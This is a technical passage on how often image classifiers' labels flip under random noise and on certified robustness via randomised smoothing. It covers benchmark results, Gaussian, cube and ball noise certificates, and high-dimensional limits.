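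Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. Li and colleagues used it on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and for landing a rocket. Wang and Tsiotras compared their own method with an earlier input-splitting method. On the collision-avoidance problems, which have five inputs, the input-splitting method settled 92 per cent and theirs settled 48 per cent. On a set of CIFAR-100 networks with 3,072 inputs, the input-splitting method settled 7 per cent and theirs up to 57 per cent.

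### How training affects the flip rate

The largest comparison of ways to make networks' predictions flip less often is *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 229 models trained on 7 datasets, with 10 architectures ranging from small convolutional networks to vision transformers. It measures probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that a correctly classified test image keeps its label under noise, averaged over all such images. For each image, this probability is 1 − P.

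The benchmark compares adversarial training with methods aimed at random noise. Adversarial training trains the network on perturbations that an attack algorithm chooses to raise the network's error. The methods aimed at random noise train it on random draws, sometimes concentrating on the draws with the largest errors. The results below are for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with noise from the cube of radius r and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The gap is robustness on training images minus robustness on test images at r = 0.03, in percentage points.

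| Training | Accuracy without noise | Flips, r = 0.03 | Flips, r = 0.12 | Gap | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 6.2 | 3 |
| One random draw per image | 94.2% | 0.9% | 29.5% | 4.8 | 3 |
| Several draws, stressing the worst | 89.9% | 1.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 11.4 | 30 |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 11.7 | 160 |

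Adversarial training reduced random flips more than the methods designed to reduce them, and Zhang and colleagues find the same in most of their comparisons. The result also held when they changed the noise. Under Gaussian noise at a radius of 0.12, the adversarially trained network kept 92 per cent of its correct labels, compared with 70 per cent for a network trained on Gaussian noise.

This is partly because random noise within a given radius can't flip the label if no perturbation within that radius can. Under the strongest attack in the benchmark, the adversarially trained network still classified 46 per cent of test images correctly, more than half of those it classified correctly without noise. The network trained on uniform random noise classified none correctly under that attack. As in the linear case, a low flip rate under random noise does not imply resistance to attack.

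Adversarial training lowers accuracy, and for weak noise this loss outweighs the benefit. Multiplying accuracy by the share of labels that survive the noise gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly under noise, apart from the few errors that noise corrects. At r = 0.03, this share is 93 per cent for training on one random draw per image and 84 per cent for adversarial training. At r = 0.08, it is 86 and 82 per cent. Adversarial training does better only at r = 0.1, with 81 per cent against 78 per cent.

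Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for methods aimed specifically at random noise. For this network, these products support that only when the noise is strong. The hybrid method, which searches for perturbations surrounded by other successful ones, loses less accuracy than standard adversarial training but takes five times as long. Adversarial training also has a larger gap between training and test images, so flip rates measured on training images would be too low.

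(The figures are not comparable with those quoted earlier from *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code for that paper appears to include images that the network misclassified before any noise was added.)

Natural disturbances can reduce robustness much more than uniform noise does. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested an 18-layer and a 50-layer residual network on images of nine classes of colorectal tissue. The 18-layer network had an accuracy of 90.7 per cent on clean images. Under motion blur, robustness fell to about 40 per cent for both networks. Under defocus, it was 66 per cent for the 18-layer network and 72 per cent for the 50-layer one. The larger network was more accurate on clean images but not consistently more robust.

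None of these disturbances is uniform in an ℓp ball. Motion blur, for example, changes an image in a direction that depends largely on the image, so the average change in f may be nonzero. A symmetric noise model does not account for this shift, even when the boundary is flat.

### Checks before using the linear formula

A few hundred evaluations of the network are usually enough to show whether the linear formula is reasonable for a given point and noise radius.

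1. Compute the gradient of the score difference for each close rival and the resulting standardised margin z. Use the largest pairwise probability and the sum as the range for P. If z comes from an attack's perturbation instead, remember that the attack can only overestimate the distance to the boundary, so the formula may underestimate P.
2. Draw noise vectors v and evaluate the score difference f at both x + rv and x − rv. The standard deviation of half the difference should be close to rσ‖g‖2, where g is the gradient at x. If it isn't, the gradient at x does not describe the function over the ball.
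3. For the same draws, average f(x + rv) and f(x − rv) and subtract f(x). Divide the mean of the results by the standard deviation from step 2. This is the shift in z caused by curvature. A shift of only 0.1 changes a flip rate of 1.5 per cent to 1.2 or 1.9 per cent. If the results also vary a lot from draw to draw, the curvature adds to the spread, and correcting for the mean alone is not enough.
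4. Count flips at two or more radii where they are common. With one dominant rival and a flat boundary, z is inversely proportional to r, so a flip rate of 1.5 per cent at one radius implies about 14 per cent at twice that radius. A clear departure from this pattern makes any extrapolation to rarer flips unsafe.
5. Compare the noise model with recorded disturbances from the real sensor or camera. Multiply each recorded change in the image by g, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products. If the sums do not average to about zero, the disturbance pushes the classifier in a preferred direction, and the uniform model does not describe it.

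If a network fails step 2, 3 or 4, the flip rate has to be estimated by counting flips among random noise samples, which requires no assumption about the boundary. A binomial confidence interval then replaces the linear formula. Multilevel splitting still works for very rare flips, but the region beyond each threshold may no longer be convex, and the random walk can miss parts of it.

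## Using flip rates to certify a distance in randomised smoothing

The flip rate under round noise determines the distance to the boundary for a linear classifier, but not for a neural network, because a small region with another label can lie right next to x and still contain almost none of the noise. Randomised smoothing therefore replaces the original network, or base classifier, with a smoothed classifier, which gives x the label that the base classifier returns most often for noisy copies of x. Such a small region hardly affects this vote, and the vote shares change only gradually as x moves, so a winning label with a large share must keep winning for some distance around x.

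Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest guarantee of this kind that Gaussian noise allows. They add an independent normal number with standard deviation σN to each coordinate. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label. If pA is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

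R = σN·Φ⁻¹(pA)

changes the smoothed label. The formula makes no assumption about the base classifier and does not contain the dimension.

### Estimating the radius

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples.

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies (100 in their experiments), run the base classifier on each and take the most common label as the candidate.
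2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From this count, compute a one-sided binomial lower limit for pA at 99.9 per cent confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σN·Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The second set of draws is necessary because the binomial limit holds only for a label chosen before the count. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower limit is 0.989 and the certified radius is 2.29σN. If pA were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σN.

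The number of samples also puts a ceiling on the radius. If every one of n copies gets the same label, the lower limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σN, even for a base classifier that returns the same label everywhere. Ten times as many samples raise the ceiling only to 4.35σN. (Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σN takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000.)

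A larger σN raises the maximum radius that can be certified but makes the noisy images harder to classify. On ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the smoothed classifier with σN = 0.25 was right on 67 per cent of images, and 49 per cent were both right and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σN = 1 it was right on only 44 per cent, but 12 per cent had a certified radius of 3. The paper reports 19 per cent for a radius of 2 and lists σN as 0.5. This must be a mistake, because 100,000 samples with that σN cannot certify a radius above 1.91.

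These radii are much smaller than the noise. At σN = 0.5, the noise on an image with 150,528 values has a typical length of 194, about a hundred times the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level. Such noisy copies are very different from clean images, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise at the same level.

Certification is slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet image on 2019 hardware. Predicting a label without a radius needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close, a share that fell to 1 per cent with 10,000 copies.

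### Why a half-space is the worst case

The proof looks for the base classifier that makes an attack easiest. Suppose an attacker moves x by a perturbation η of ℓ2 length s. The noisy copies are now centred on x + η instead of x. At a point x + u, the density of the moved noise divided by the density of the original noise is

exp((2u·η − s²)/(2σN²)).

This ratio depends on u only through u·η and increases with it. Let H be the half-space where u·η ≤ s·σN·Φ⁻¹(pA). The original noise lands in H with probability pA. If k is the density ratio on the boundary of H, the ratio is at most k inside H and greater than k outside.

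Let A be the region where the actual base classifier returns the winning label. The original noise lands in A with probability pA, the same as for H. Removing the overlap from both regions therefore leaves two parts with equal probability under the original noise. Under the moved noise, the part of A outside H has at least k times this probability, and the part of H outside A has at most k times this probability. The moved noise is therefore at least as likely to land in A as in H. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, applied to testing which centre the noise came from.

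The half-space is easy to handle. Under the moved noise, u·η/s is normal with mean s and standard deviation σN, so it lands in H with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σN).

This is above one half exactly when s is below σN·Φ⁻¹(pA). A label with more than half the vote always wins, so the argument also covers more than two classes. Since the base classifier could be the half-space H, no larger radius can be certified from pA alone.

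(With a separate upper limit pB on the runner-up's share, Cohen and colleagues prove a radius of ½σN·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). Their procedure simply sets pB = 1 − pA, which gives the formula above.)

For a linear base classifier, the exact Gaussian formula gives a flip probability of Q(δ2/σN), so pA = Φ(δ2/σN) and the certified radius is

σN·Φ⁻¹(Φ(δ2/σN)) = δ2.

The certificate therefore inverts the linear flip formula, and for a linear classifier it gives the true distance, apart from sampling error. Smoothing does not change a linear classifier, because its flip probability is always below one half and so the original label always wins the vote. For any other base classifier, R is the distance at which a flat boundary would produce the observed vote, and the smoothed classifier's boundary is at least that far away.

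The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier's label. In the earlier example of a class that fills a ball in 3,072 dimensions, with x just inside the surface, more than 99 per cent of the noise landed outside the ball. A smoothed classifier would give x the other class's label and certify that label, possibly with a large radius.

### Uniform noise from a cube

Suppose the noise is uniform on the cube [−λ, λ]^d instead. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the certificate by comparing the cube around x with the cube around x + η. In the overlap the two noise densities are equal, so a base classifier contributes the same amount to the vote before and after the move. The worst base classifier therefore returns the winning label throughout the part of the old cube that the new one leaves behind,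 and nowhere in the newly covered part. The winning label's share falls by the fraction of the old cube left behind, which is

1 − (1 − |η1|/(2λ))·…·(1 − |ηd|/(2λ)) ≤ ‖η‖1/(2λ).

The two sides are equal when only one coordinate moves. The share stays above one half as long as

‖η‖1 < 2λ(pA − ½).

This certified radius can never exceed λ, even if all the noisy copies get the same label, so Lee and colleagues call it inadequate.

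The certified radius is exact for a linear classifier with a single nonzero weight. With w = (1, 0, …, 0), the flip probability is (1 − δ1/λ)/2, so pA − ½ is δ1/(2λ) and the certified radius is δ1.

For equal weights it is far too small. If every weight is 1, then δ1 = m, and w·(noise) is nearly normal with standard deviation λ√(d/3). Close to the boundary, pA − ½ is the standard normal density at zero, 0.399, times m√3/(λ√d). Multiplying by 2λ gives a certified radius of

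√(6/π)·δ1/√d ≈ 1.38·δ1/√d.

With 3,072 weights, the certified distance is 2.5 per cent of the true distance, and this share shrinks as the input moves away from the boundary. The certificate has to hold for every base classifier that could have produced the same vote, including one that relies on a single coordinate.

Even so, cube noise is a good choice against ℓ1 attacks. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) compared many noise distributions and got their best ℓ1 results with cube noise. On ImageNet, they certified 49 per cent of test images at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 40 per cent for the previous best method, which used Laplace noise. At a radius of 4, the figures were 25 and 14 per cent.

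Their explanation is geometric. If the noise is uniform on a convex set, shifting the set a short distance leaves uncovered a volume equal to that distance times the area of the set's projection along the direction of the shift. An ℓ1 attacker gets the longest Euclidean shift by changing a single coordinate, and among sets of equal volume, the cube has the smallest worst-case projection along the axes. The Euclidean ball is best in the same sense against ℓ2 attacks. This optimality concerns points whose pA is only just above one half.

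Gaussian noise also certifies a radius of σN·Φ⁻¹(pA) against ℓ1 attacks, because a perturbation's ℓ2 length never exceeds its ℓ1 length. With the same standard deviation per coordinate, noise from the cube certifies a radius of 3.46σN·(pA − ½), which is larger than the Gaussian radius until pA reaches about 93 per cent. Certifying a large radius requires strong noise, under which few images have a pA that high.

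### Uniform noise from a round ball

In high dimension, noise from an ℓ2 ball of radius λ affects a linear classifier almost as Gaussian noise does. The certificate may not be close to the Gaussian one, however, because the ball has a sharp edge and a base classifier's predictions could depend on it.

As with the cube, the winning label loses at most the part of the old ball that the new one leaves behind. Two balls whose centres are a distance s apart overlap in two equal caps, each beyond height s/2. By the earlier formula for a cap, the overlap is therefore a fraction

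I(1 − s²/(4λ²); (d + 1)/2, 1/2)

of either ball, or about 2Q(s√d/(2λ)) when d is large. The winning label keeps a majority as long as the fraction left behind is below pA − ½, which means an overlap above 3/2 − pA. At pA = 0.99, the overlap must exceed 0.51, so Q(s√d/(2λ)) must exceed 0.255. The normal tail has this value at 0.659, and the certified radius is

s = 2 × 0.659·λ/√d ≈ 1.32λ/√d.

A linear classifier with pA = 0.99 has its boundary at 2.33λ/√d, so the certificate covers only 57 per cent of the true distance. Yang and colleagues' formula for the radius, which uses an inverse beta function, agrees with this calculation.

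The worst base classifier here is very different from a half-space. After a move of 1.32λ/√d, which is tiny compared with λ, a crescent containing 49 per cent of the old ball lies outside the new one. A base classifier could return the winning label throughout that crescent and in just enough of the overlap to bring the label's share of the old ball up to 99 per cent. After the move, the noise can no longer land in the crescent. Gaussian noise has no such edge, because its length typically varies by much more than such a small move changes it.

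The following table compares the certificates with the true distances of linear classifiers. The figures follow from the formulas above and are not published results. The columns for the round ball assume a large d.

| pA | Gaussian: certificate and true δ2 (in σN) | Round ball: certificate (in λ/√d) | Round ball: true δ2 (in λ/√d) | Cube: certificate (in λ) | Cube, 3,072 equal weights: true δ1 (in λ) |
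|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 41 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.32 | 2.33 | 0.98 | 74 |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 1.35 | 3.72 | 1.00 | 119 |

For the round ball, the certificate is almost exact near the boundary but stops growing at 1.35λ/√d. This cap matters little in practice, because most images certified at large radii have a moderate pA. Yang and colleagues found that round distributions, including the uniform ball, performed about as well as Gaussian noise against ℓ2 attacks, but no better.

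### Inferring how close the errors are

Smoothing replaces the network. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked what the error rate in Gaussian noise reveals about the original network. They assume that noise does not change the true label, so for a correctly classified image the error rate μ is the flip probability. A linear classifier then has its nearest error at a distance of

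−σN·Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σN = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions the noise has a typical length of 5.54, so a typical noisy copy is more than 20 times as far away as the nearest error.

Ford and colleagues tested this on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1 per cent error rate and used an attack algorithm to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. The network with adversarial training departed from it the most, with errors further away than predicted. They conclude that the closeness of adversarial examples is unsurprising, given how often the same networks misclassify noisy images.

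The attack can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error. Its results agree less closely with the half-space formula for single images. For a photograph of a panda, noise with σN = 0.08 gave the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1 per cent of draws. The formula predicts that the nearest point with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But a second attack, which could target any wrong label, found "indri" at 0.024. If the "indri" region were a half-space at that distance, 38 per cent of the noise draws would fall in it. Either noise produces that label very often, or its region near the image is much smaller than a half-space.

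Ford and colleagues also give a theorem that holds for every classifier. Take any set of errors that Gaussian noise around x hits with probability μ below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, among all such sets, a half-space has the smallest neighbourhood. More precisely, noise lands within a distance s of the error set with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + s/σN).

At s = −σN·Φ⁻¹(μ) this is one half, so at least half of the noisy copies of x lie within that distance of an error. In the experiments, the median distances the attack found from noisy copies to errors were close to this limit for all five networks. Moving the errors much further from typical noisy images would require reducing the error rate in noise.

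Training a network to classify unseen noisy images accurately is difficult. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σN = 0.15 classified 99.9 per cent of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of the noisy test images.

The theorem bounds the distance to an error from a typical noisy copy of x, but not from x itself. Suppose σN = 0.1 and d = 3,072, and let the errors be all points more than 5.71 from x. Noisy copies fall in this set about 1 per cent of the time. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from x and about 0.16 from an error, which is within the limit of 0.23. But x is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the linear prediction. A thin spike of errors can also reach almost to x without noticeably raising μ. The error rate alone therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the clean image's distance to an error, and the evidence for the linear relation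 at clean images is experimental.

The relation can fail, as it did for one of their networks, a handwritten-digit classifier with adversarial training. It resisted small ℓ∞ attacks, apparently because it had learned to turn each pixel black or white at a threshold. But in Gaussian noise with σN = 0.3 it was right only 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network.

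−σN·Φ⁻¹(μ) equals Cohen and colleagues' certified radius with pA = 1 − μ. It is a lower bound on the distance from x to a point the smoothed classifier labels differently, and an upper bound on the median distance from a noisy copy of x to the base classifier's nearest error. Both bounds are exact when the base classifier's errors form a half-space.

### Limits in high dimension

The Gaussian certificate also covers attacks in other norms. For p up to 2 the ℓp radius is simply R, because ‖η‖2 ≤ ‖η‖p. For p above 2, the ℓ2 length of a perturbation can be as large as d^(1/2 − 1/p) times its ℓp length, so the certified ℓp radius is

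R/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

The ℓ∞ radius is R/√d. With σN = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, it is at most 0.0049 for an image with 150,528 values, or 1.25 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

A certificate based only on the vote can't avoid the loss of √d, because the same vote can come from linear classifiers with different ℓ∞ distances. If the base classifier is linear with equal weights, its ℓ∞ distance is δ2/√d, which matches the certificate. If only one weight is nonzero, the distance is δ2 and the certificate is too small by a factor of √d.

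Three papers from 2020 investigated whether a different noise distribution would help. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise with independent, identically distributed coordinates. For a large class of such distributions, they proved that the certified ℓp radius for p above 2 shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), the Gaussian rate. Uniform noise from a ball does worse, with upper bounds on the radius of order 1/d for the ℓ1 ball and 1/d^(1 − 1/p) for the cube.

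The overlap argument confirms this for cube noise and ℓ∞ attacks. If every coordinate moves by the same amount, each shift reduces the overlap further, and Lee and colleagues get a radius of 2λ(1 − (3/2 − pA)^(1/d)). At pA = 0.99 this is about 1.35λ/d, or 0.00044λ in 3,072 dimensions.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves lower bounds on the amount of noise that any distribution needs to certify a given ℓp radius. When p > 2, the noise in each coordinate has to grow with the dimension, and may become large enough to obscure the image. Yang and colleagues point out that this evidence is indirect, because it does not rule out a classifier that can handle so much noise.

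Yang and colleagues addressed classification directly. They require two things of a smoothing method:

- if the winning label has a share of at least ½ + s at a point, it keeps at least half the vote everywhere within a distance ε;
- for any two points at least a distance 1 apart, some base classifier gets noticeably different votes.

The second condition is very weak, since without it no classifier could reliably tell the two points apart after smoothing. But for small enough s, the two conditions imply that ε is at most a constant times the minimum of 1 and d^(1/p − 1/2). For ℓ∞, that minimum is again 1/√d. The theorem also covers noise whose distribution varies from point to point. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on d for every p.

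Roughly, the proof measures the distance between two noise distributions by the largest difference in votes that any base classifier could produce. It considers d small steps of equal length, one along each axis. Their sum has the same ℓ∞ norm as a single step, so an ℓ∞ attacker who can make one step can also make the combined one. But when each step's direction along its axis is random, the combined step typically changes the noise distribution by at least order √d times as much as a single step does. A smoothing method that keeps single steps distinguishable must therefore react strongly to some combined step.

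The theorem limits only methods that use pA alone. For a linear classifier, one can compute δ∞ exactly from the weights, so the obstacle is a lack of information about the base classifier. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that certifies larger radii by collecting more statistics from the base classifier, but it is about 100 times slower than using pA alone. They also leave open whether methods designed for many classes could do better, because current methods consider only the two most likely labels.

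For ℓ2 attacks, the Gaussian formula doesn't contain d, and Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images even help. A 224 by 224 pixel image stays recognisable at noise levels that make a 56 by 56 one unrecognisable, so σN can grow with the resolution. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives a less optimistic account of high-dimensional inputs. It smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and uses the results to derive an ℓ2 certificate for the full image.

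### Cheaper certificates

Most of the computation for a certificate goes into estimating pA. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) avoids sampling for ℓ1 attacks by replacing the cube's added noise with a random scheme that lets one compute the vote exactly. This removes the confidence level and the statistical loss, and the base classifier also performs better.

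Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, weaken the guarantee instead. Their method computes a score from a single noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the score is above a threshold. They set the threshold using unlabelled images from the same source as the future inputs. This limits how often, averaged over future images, the method approves a prediction that an attacker has flipped.

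The ImageNet test used σN = 0.5, a radius of 0.14 and a 5 per cent limit on wrong approvals. All methods used 50 noisy copies to choose the label.

| Method | Images certified | Network runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70% | 2,000 | For each image, with high confidence |
| Single-copy score | 56% | 51 | On average over images |
| Single-copy score, then smoothing if it rejects | 72% | 829 | On average over images |

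An average guarantee is much weaker for someone worried about a particular image. It allows one wrong approval per 20 inputs, and the wrong approvals could all fall in one class. The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the true rate can be higher with an unlucky set.

The saving also looks smaller when compared with ordinary smoothing that uses fewer noisy copies. At this radius, the pointwise certificate only needs pA to be above Φ(0.28), or 61 per cent. If 15 noisy copies all get the same label, the binomial limit shows this with 99.9 per cent confidence. For images with a pA above 80 per cent, 200 copies would almost always suffice. One could therefore certify clear-cut images with about a tenth of the computation and keep the guarantee for each of them. At radii of two or three times σN this no longer works, because pA has to be much closer to 1 and the number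 of samples needed rises steeply.
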